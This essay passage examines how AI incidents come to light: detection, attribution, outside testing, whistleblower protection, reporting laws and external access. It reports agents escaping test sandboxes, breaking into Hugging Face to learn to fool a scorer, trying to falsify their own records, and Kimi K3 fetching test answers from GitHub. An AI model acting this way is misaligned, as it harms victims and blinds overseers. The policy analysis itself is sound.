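Some agents leave public traces. The OpenAI agents that took over a German programmers' website would have been hard to miss, and GovAI mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Volunteers who review such a project can see what an agent submitted, but not what task it was doing or whether its operator approved.

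Outsiders can also spot risks in published research before an incident happens, if they understand the research. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by a columnist in The Korea Times, argues that foreigners underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

Reporters have also exposed incidents, including the breaches by Google's Gemini models and the Navy's drone boat accidents, but they usually need a victim, an employee or an official to talk to them. Press freedom therefore makes the other channels more effective. It cannot replace them if nobody outside a small team knows what happened.

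### Whose agent was it?

A victim that notices a break-in may not know that an AI agent was responsible. People have long used automated scripts to attack computers, so speed and persistence are only hints that an agent was involved. Hugging Face recognised that agents had attacked it, but wrote in its notice that the model behind them was "still not known" (Willison, 2026).

A victim that identifies the model must also find out who was operating it. Agents may work from rented servers or machines they have already broken into, so an attack's source address may belong to another victim. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the operator by comparing their records, which required OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have had grounds for suspicion, but a developer can deny a suspicion much more easily than matching records.

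Open weights make it harder to identify who was running a model when an incident happened. The developer of a closed model usually handles its customers' requests, so its records may show which customer ran a particular agent. But anyone can download an open model and run it privately. If investigators proved that an agent running on Kimi K3 had attacked a hospital, they still would not know whether the operator was Moonshot, a criminal gang or a careless student. If Moonshot denied responsibility, they could not tell whether it was telling the truth or hiding an accident.

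GovAI recommends rules on which records developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators. Either would help when a developer obeys the rules, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox may discard whatever identifies it or falsify its records, as OpenAI's agents experimented with doing.

### Testing a model after release

Outsiders can find flaws in a released model without waiting for an accident, and open weights make this much easier. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), US government evaluators downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on their own servers. They did not need Z.ai's permission, and the company could not watch the tests or change the model during them.

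CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, areas where Z.ai had published no results. The model never refused on ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

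CAISI could also check Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private software engineering test that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other tests, one in science and one in mathematics.

CAISI could reach the closed American models only through online services. To measure the models' full capabilities, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which are not available to the public. A government institute may be able to arrange such access with a company, but an independent researcher usually has to test the version the company offers to customers.

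Kimi K3 shows how hosting can limit outside testing. Moonshot released the model as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before that deadline. Because of how the model was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on just one. They still found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

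Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 revealed behaviour that the institutes had not reported. The company gave the model cybersecurity challenges in a sandbox. Frontier Security believed the sandbox was offline, but the settings allowed some outgoing traffic, including connections to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model discovered this, copied the test's files from GitHub and searched them for the answers, according to Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

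Kimi K3 cheated by using an internet connection left open in its test sandbox. It attacked no outside system and, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) points out, did not need to hack anything to get online. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free software from AISI, and called the open connection a leak. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users have to configure Inspect's restrictions themselves. Frontier's chief executive accepted that the sandbox had leaked, but argued that Kimi K3 seemed to lack the internal restraint of other models. To establish that, researchers would have to show that other models did not use the same open connection when they had access to it.

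The test also shows how errors can arise as news of an incident spreads. The software-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) wrongly places the tests in the UK, apparently because an American company had used a British institute's software. Anyone using that database to count incidents by country could assign this one to the wrong country.

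### What a finished model cannot reveal

Even open weights contain no log of a model's training. Kimi K3's behaviour in Frontier's sandbox makes it plausible that the model also looked for answers online during training. But only Moonshot's records could show whether it did, how far it got or whether anyone else's computers were involved.

A clean result from outside tests would prove just as little. A developer that catches a model breaking out of its sandbox can train it to stop, and the released version may then pass every outside test. The developer might also abandon the model, and then no outsider would get to test it. After the Hugging Face attack, even the investigators OpenAI invited could not run the main model responsible.

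Whether outsiders can detect an incident depends at least as much on the stage at which it happens as on the type of programme. If an agent misbehaves in training and never leaves the developer's network, there is no victim to complain and no released model to examine. The same applies to an agent that the developer's staff use internally, unless it damages something belonging to a customer or supplier. After release, thousands of users may run into the same flaw, and researchers can try to reproduce it.

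Suppose, using invented numbers, that when an agent breaks into another company, there is a 40 per cent chance that the victim notices and identifies it, a 10 per cent chance that somebody recognises a public trace and a 10 per cent chance that an employee talks. If these chances are independent, the chance that the incident is exposed in at least one of these ways is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 51 per cent. If the agent stays inside the developer's network, only an employee can expose the incident, and the chance of discovery falls to 10 per cent. The choice between disclosure and concealment depends partly on this chance.

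### Protection for people who talk

Outsiders depend heavily on employees to learn about incidents during training and internal use. An employee who discloses one may lose their job and, in some programmes, may go to prison.

| Setting | Who has protection | Whom they can safely tell |
|---|---|---|
| China | People who report threats to network security | The authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential |
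| European Union | Workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act | Their employer or a regulator, and the public in limited circumstances |
| California | Staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the most serious risks | Certain people inside the company, the state's attorney general and federal authorities |
| Classified US programmes | Government staff and many contractors | Inspectors general and Congress, through approved channels |

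China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to the authorities, but it offers no comparable protection to people who tell a journalist. Colville adds that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policies of their own. An engineer who follows the law may therefore tell a regulator about an accident without the public finding out.

European law goes furthest in protecting whistleblowers, and since August 2026 the EU's general protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They are also protected if they go public when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, most leading laboratories are outside the EU, and a European court could do little for an engineer in Hangzhou dismissed by her Chinese employer.

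California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects a narrower group of workers, mainly when they report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident like the Medicare breach would fall far short of that threshold, though the state's general employment law also protects workers who tell the government about a suspected crime. Neither law gives staff a clear right to take their concerns to the press.

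Employment contracts can silence people too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it.

Staff on classified American programmes can take their concerns to an inspector general and, by set procedures, to Congress. The law forbids their superiors from punishing them for this, including by withdrawing their security clearance. That protection is hard to enforce because courts have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, and staff who lose their clearance cannot do the job. Giving classified information to a reporter can be a crime. The EU's whistleblower law does not override the rules protecting classified information either.

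### What can stay hidden

| Programme | Incidents that are hard to hide | Incidents that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Classified military programme | Physical accidents that satellites, allies or local people can see | Failures in training, errors that staff caught in time, and break-ins that nobody traces |
| Chinese developer with open weights, private or state-backed | Flaws in released models, and break-ins that a foreign victim traces | Failures in training, and break-ins at Chinese organisations that tell only the authorities |
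| American company with closed models | Break-ins that victims notice, and faults that many customers encounter | Failures in training, flaws in models for internal use, and break-ins that victims miss |

Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek belong in the same group because both publish open weights and work under Chinese law. What an outside tester can find depends little on who owns the developer and much more on secrecy, since a classified programme neither releases its models nor lets its staff speak freely. An American company may also keep its most capable model to itself for months, during which outsiders can learn about the model only from the company, its staff or the people its AI agents harm.

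The table holds only if victims who know what happened say so, and they do not always do so. A company may keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. An intelligence agency that found a rival country's AI agent in its network might say nothing, because an announcement would reveal how it had detected the agent. Both governments could then know about an AI accident without the public in either country learning of it.

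## Who must be told of an AI incident

An intelligence agency that finds a rival country's AI agent in its network may keep quiet, but more and more laws require the agent's developer to tell someone. As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since passed its own law, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under these laws, developers report first to an authority, usually in confidence, and none of the laws requires a developer to tell the organisation that its agent has broken into.

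### Thresholds and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it | Public disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | A cybersecurity incident above a set level of damage | One, two or four hours, depending on the operator | Regulators and police, or an agency's own cybersecurity department | None required | Fines, heavier if a late or false report has serious consequences |
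| China's vulnerability rules (2021) | A company learns of a flaw in its own product | Two days | The industry ministry | Usually only once there is a fix | Fines |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Two to 15 days, under a code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
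| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office within the state's financial regulator | An annual report by that office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

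China's incident reporting measures came into force on November 1, 2025, and set deadlines that depend on who runs the network. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to report, central government agencies have two, and all other operators have four. Officials who receive a report about critical infrastructure then have 30 minutes to pass the worst cases on to national authorities.

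DeepSeek, Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably all have four hours to report an incident on their research networks, so on paper a state-backed laboratory gets no more time than a private one. Most operators report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, but a central government agency reports to its own cybersecurity department. That department has to tell the national regulator only if the incident is in the top two of four severity grades. A ministry that ran an AI programme could therefore satisfy the rule by reporting a moderately serious accident only to its own cybersecurity department.

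The threshold is also fairly high. An incident qualifies if, for example, it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), leaks the personal information of more than a million citizens, or stops a critical system for more than ten minutes. Alibaba's agent, which mined cryptocurrency on the company's own training servers, probably did too little damage to count.

Under the vulnerability rules, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before there is a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Rules like these may help explain why Z.ai moved its findings to state databases, but they would not require it to report an escaped agent.

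The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists them: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks.

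Chinese and European rules both accept an incomplete first report. A Chinese operator can begin with the basic facts and send the rest later, but it must provide a full review of causes, damage and accountability within 30 days of resolving the incident. In Europe, a developer has to report what it knows and say what is missing. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish investigating first, which would be a poor excuse under either system.

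The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The Californian fine is far less than a large developer might lose from a lawsuit or from nervous customers, so the law will probably influence companies that already want to comply more than those considering hiding an accident.

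China punishes individuals as well as companies when a late, missing or false report leads to serious consequences. But it may reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. This resembles a safe harbour, though the operator can't be sure of leniency when it reports.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

GovAI notes that officials in California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold. Their view is understandable given the text of SB 53, because the attack injured nobody and did far less than the $1 billion of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. The attack could have qualified only under the provision on models that deceive their own developer to get around controls or monitoring. That provision applies only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially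 increased, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke.

That provision arguably applies. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, and found that some had tried to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI had identified its agents on July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4. These findings, the strongest evidence that the breach was reportable, became public three weeks later, on August 26.

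The EU's list of serious harms is broader. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice also names cyberattacks. OpenAI had signed the code, so if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had until July 25 to report it. It notified the European authorities. The duty to report already applied in July, though the European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2.

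*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the market, and one of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start, suggests that a model used purely for internal work may not count. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI appears to have released by then, took part in the attack alongside an unreleased model. If every agent had been based on an unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

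The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so an agent that breaks into a server without damaging anything may fall outside the definition. The category of cybersecurity breaches comes from the code, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a break-in caused no serious harm to property and so need not be reported.

New York's law probably would not have covered the attack either, even if it had been in force. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 might have, because it included cases in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers replaced this with wording close to California's. New York will therefore receive reports of much the same rare events as California, but sooner.

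In China, the duty to report would depend mainly on the damage. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a Chinese company that hosts AI models, the victim would have four hours to report the attack once its losses passed one of the thresholds. The developer would clearly have to report only if its own network had suffered enough damage. Otherwise, the regulator might learn of the attack from the victim and have to work out for itself whose agents were responsible, as Hugging Face did.

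Australia had no reporting law specific to AI when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, so the duty falls on the victim, Services Australia, instead of the developer. The legislation planned for 2027 could change that. Until parliament passes it, any recommendation that the government accepts places no legal duty on developers.

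### The unfinished process in Washington

The United States has no federal law of this kind, though the Trump administration has at times spoken as if it did. In early October 2026, Anthropic revealed that its models had sent the false police tip and the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force Trump had set up days earlier, responded that developers must report such incidents immediately. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force considers reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But it did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not report.

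The task force's demands went further than any of the laws in the table. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, wanted Anthropic to be fully open with everyone affected and with the public, and expected compensation for those harmed, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

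An advisory group cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and Clayton seemed to accept this a week later. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on October 17 he said the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

By then the task force had begun to design a reporting process, a job it gave to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, at its first formal meeting on October 15 (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At that meeting it also adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models and who is accountable for them. The charter started a 120-day period for the task force's work, which would end in mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

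The next day three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during training and testing. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two definitions that matter most for reporting. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator imposed. A near miss is an event that falls short of this but makes an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

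Neither definition requires a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face attack was plainly a control incident, because OpenAI had set its agents to exploit software in a test and they attacked a real company. An OpenAI team had earlier seen agents reach the internet, in late May, and that would also have counted as at least a near miss, and perhaps as a control incident that had so far done little harm.

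The word "uninstructed" excludes many incidents, however. If an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, even though its operator did not want them. This makes sense if the purpose is to study agents that depart from their instructions on their own, but it is less useful to a company whose files the hijacked agent has deleted. The guidance also leaves developers to decide which events are "significant".

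According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the voluntary guidance asks developers to meet any existing reporting duties, to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public "where appropriate" as early as feasible. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga, a security company, objects that the guidance is written for developers and overlooks the organisations their agents break into. He counts about 30 incidents that four American developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that roughly half reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the point because Mitiga sells protection to potential victims, but the omission is real.

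MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will revise its main handbook on responding to cybersecurity incidents, may add a part on AI malfunctions, and will examine what information about AI incidents organisations need to share. The resulting guidance could give developers a common vocabulary, which would make reports easier to compare, but NIST cannot punish companies for ignoring it.

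Michael told the task force on November 12 that he had made progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On December 3 the administration met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams, hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models and announce how they would stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways, all by the end of the year. By the end of January they would have minimum standards for internal controls, and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

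The companies set no date for a reporting rule. In early December 2026, an American developer whose agent broke into a company's servers still had no general federal duty to report the break-in as an AI incident, though other laws might apply to particular data or industries.

### The case for confidential reports

Confidential reporting appeals to developers that fear lawsuits, but it also has some benefits for everyone else. People tend to be more candid when their accounts will not appear in the press or be used in court. A company that expects the public, its insurers and future opponents in court to read its report may leave out the mistakes that others could learn from. Publishing a detailed description of how an agent escaped may also help attackers until other developers have fixed the same vulnerability.

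The best evidence for these claims comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

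The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report near misses in 1975. Few people want to confess an error to the agency that can suspend their licence, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA still runs the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts may telephone a reporter for details, but they then remove identifying information and return the part of the form that names the sender.

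The FAA waives a fine or suspension only if the person broke a rule unintentionally, sent the report within ten days and has no violation on record from the previous five years. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace and reports it will therefore probably keep her licence, though the FAA can still record the violation. There is no protection for crimes, for accidents or for people who show that they are not competent to fly.

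NASA has received more than two million reports. It publishes a monthly bulletin and a searchable database of the anonymised accounts, so pilots can read about a colleague's mistake without learning who made it. It also alerts the FAA and manufacturers to urgent hazards.

The reports can't be used to measure how often anything happens, because they are voluntary and the promise of immunity encourages some kinds of report more than others. Nobody can say precisely how many crashes they have prevented. But the programme has led people to describe a vast number of errors that no outsider had witnessed, and anyone can study their accounts.

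Under most AI laws, the authority knows which company reported an incident, but the public learns neither the company's name nor, in most cases, what happened. California's annual summary comes closest to NASA's approach, but a yearly summary would be of little use to a developer whose agents are already exploiting the same weakness.

Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI. Thousands of American pilots might have misread a particular clearance, but only a handful of companies run a thousand agents at once, so a useful description of an incident might identify the developer. NASA's programme protects individuals such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, not the airlines that employ them. A similar programme for AI might have encouraged someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May to tell outsiders, but it would have done much less to ease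 the company's legal concerns.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which arguments about confidentiality often treat as the same thing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. NASA's evidence is about information sharing, and mostly concerns near misses. It is weak support for keeping quiet about a break-in that has already harmed somebody, since American aviation has a separate public body that investigates accidents and publishes the findings.

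Reporting can be both confidential and mandatory. European aviation law, for example, requires pilots to report certain events within 72 hours and protects their identities.

### When the recipient is also a customer

A confidential report protects the authority that receives it as well as the company that sends it, because the authority can keep the incident secret by doing nothing. Du Pont said it had told the government's local office about its reactor incidents at Savannah River, but the public learned of some of them only three decades later.

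The American government is now a large customer of the companies that may have to report to it. In June 2026 Michael said that the number of federal employees using AI each month had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He expected most of the Defense Department to be using AI in some way by the end of the year. Michael is also the official designing the reporting process, and news that one of these suppliers had lost control of its agents would raise awkward questions about his own department's purchases.

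The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him as saying in November that the administration wanted to give Americans confidence in the companies, because otherwise Congress might write a regulation "that could kill the industry". An official who holds that view has a reason to want prompt incident reports for himself and fewer alarming stories in the press.

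A poor relationship with the government can discourage a company from reporting incidents as much as a close one can. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its deals after the company refused to let it use Claude without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Anthropic might reasonably worry about how the Pentagon would use a candid account of the company's failures.

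NIST, the more technical recipient, is also less separate than it looks. It receives the voluntary reports through CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the centre that tested the Chinese models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but reports that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The NSA has its own conflict because it both protects networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a report explaining how an agent got through someone's defences could be useful for either purpose.

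Critics of China's vulnerability rules make the same complaint. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese government hackers use more flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. Both examples show why a company or a foreign government might doubt that the recipient of a report cares only about safety, though neither shows that a government has suppressed a report of an AI incident.

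Secrecy was already habitual before the task force existed. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how the companies develop their models, but many of its details were confidential.

GovAI's recommendations would make it harder for a developer or a government to conceal a serious failure. They would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that somebody other than the developer and the official who received the report would know the facts. Developers would also have to plan how to fix a failure, regulators would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn the lessons. A government could still ask all of them to keep quiet, but many people would have to comply.

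GovAI also wants reporting laws to cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would close the gap that may have let the Hugging Face attack fall outside California's law, and it would also cover the warnings that came before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report in late May that its agents were reaching the internet, an outsider might have asked why the tests were still running in July.

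Requiring reports of near misses could produce more than a regulator can handle. OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs after the attack. If one run in ten million counted as a near miss, every billion runs would produce 100 reports. A regulator with a small staff could easily overlook the important one, as OpenAI's own responders did. Legislators would therefore need a threshold based on what an agent did, such as crossing a boundary its operator had set, and a short form for milder cases.

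GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The aviation rules, which give pilots no immunity for a crash, suggest a limit. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have received lenient treatment for promptly reporting the message board in May, but not for the break-in at Hugging Face. If the safe harbour also covered the break-in, a developer would have less reason to act on the earlier warning.

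The Trump administration has moved towards some legal relief, though accounts differ on who would get it. Bloomberg reported after the November 12 meeting, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes the relief as being for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. CNA likewise wrote about protecting critical infrastructure providers that report incidents.

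If Geller and CNA are right, the relief would encourage victims to speak but leave developers' incentives largely unchanged. That could still help, because a victim's report can expose a developer that has said nothing. But it would not reveal an incident like the Medicare breach, where the victim did not know anything had happened.

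## Does outside access bring withheld findings to light?

Reporting rules depend on what a developer or victim chooses to report. An outside body that gathers its own evidence can correct a false or incomplete account, but only if it is free to publish. An outside body met both conditions in the investigation of a Chinese air crash, but the public still waited four years.

### The recorder from flight MU5735

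On March 21, 2022, China Eastern flight MU5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived from its cruising altitude into a hillside and killed all 132 people on board. The Chinese state controls the airline, and the state's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), led the investigation.

Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes runs the inquiry, but the country that designed or built the aircraft may take part. These rules gave a role to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that the flight data recorder went to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington for analysis.

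Chinese officials promised a transparent investigation. A month after the crash, the CAAC reported that the aircraft had been airworthy, the weather good and the cargo harmless. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials believed somebody had crashed the plane deliberately, and the Chinese authorities accused the newspaper of "misleading the public". The CAAC issued short statements on the first and second anniversaries, but neither explained the crash. Under international rules, a final report should be published within a year if possible, but China had not published one by May 2026.

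AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* describes how the CAAC refused a public information request for an update, citing "potential risks to national security and social stability". AirlineGeeks took this from a Hong Kong news site, which did not identify the applicant. The refusal was probably lawful, because China's open government rules let officials withhold anything that might endanger social stability.

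According to American Courant (2026), a little-known site and the only source for these details, a private Chinese citizen filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in January 2026. People of any nationality can use the Act. The NTSB released its files on April 29.

The data show that the switches controlling the fuel to both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" at the same moment, while the plane was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it (Malay Mail, 2026), so an accidental knock is an unlikely cause. The engines slowed, and the plane pitched down and rolled completely over. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

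The recorder also logged the pilots' control wheels turning back and forth. *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes two experts on the movements. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thought that somebody had crashed the plane on purpose and that at least two people had fought over the controls. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit, possibly from one pilot, but called the evidence of a struggle "not overwhelming or totally conclusive".

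The data do not show who moved the switches or why. The flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, when the engines could no longer supply electricity, so it missed most of the fall. Cockpit audio might answer both questions. Particle.news' *NTSB Data Shows Both Engine Fuel Switches Moved to Cutoff*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that American analysts recovered four voice recordings and sent them to the CAAC. The NTSB did not release them, and American law tightly restricts the publication of cockpit recordings. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) therefore says only that the data support the theory of a deliberate act.

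### Why the NTSB could publish

The first condition was that a second body held the evidence. The NTSB had extracted the data itself and kept a copy, so it did not have to rely on the CAAC's description. American officials had already told The Wall Street Journal their conclusion in 2022, but the Chinese authorities could dismiss an anonymous briefing much more easily than the recorder data.

The second condition was a law that required the NTSB to publish. International rules forbid countries that assist an inquiry to release its documents without the consent of the country in charge. But an American statute requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report is out or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. From March 2024, Beijing could no longer keep the flight data secret by delaying its report. The data remained unpublished for another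 two years, apparently because nobody had asked for it.

Disclosure required both independent access to the evidence and a duty to publish. The CAAC had the same data and the voice recordings, but Chinese law let it keep them secret. A body with a duty to publish but no evidence of its own could have published only what the CAAC gave it.

The release may also lead a government that dislikes seeing its secrets published in Washington to use its own laboratory next time, since the country in charge of an inquiry can generally choose who reads the recorders. METR worried that its report on OpenAI might deter other developers in the same way.

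### Who can examine an AI developer

No international rule gives another country the right to take part in an AI investigation. If a Chinese laboratory's agent caused an accident while running on American chips, the United States would have no right to see the records. Outside access to AI developers depends on national or European law, or on the developer's consent.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to help. A developer that refuses risks a fine. If a developer had reported an incident only vaguely, the Commission could ask for the records.

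Publication is less certain. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it does not oblige the Commission to publish what each evaluation finds. Citizens and residents can request the Commission's documents under a separate EU law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. An applicant asking for the logs of an escaped agent would probably get a refusal or a heavily redacted file.

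The powers apply to any developer that puts its models on the European market, regardless of who owns the developer. If Shanghai AI Laboratory offered a sufficiently capable model there, the Commission could ask to examine it, as it could with one of OpenAI's. But the Commission would struggle to enforce a demand for records kept in Shanghai. The Act also exempts purely military systems.

The UK's AISI has much weaker legal powers but more testing experience. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and it examines unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It can study public models without a special agreement, as it did with Kimi K3. When it reports on an unreleased model, AISI has to consider whether a developer that objects to the report will let it test the next model.

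In August 2026 AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own test runs. This is modest evidence that a state body will admit to problems in work it set up, which counts against the view that state direction leads to concealment. The admission was easier than some, because the models came from private companies and AISI's job is to find such behaviour. It is weak evidence of whether AISI would publish a developer's accident if the developer wanted it kept secret. Britain's freedom-of-information law covers AISI but exempts information that a company has supplied in confidence.

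In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Embedded evaluators could see much more than someone who tests a finished model. They might read training records soon after an incident, before anyone has chosen which to hand over, and question the staff who were on duty. They could have asked why OpenAI's tests continued after the warnings in June, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood ruled out.

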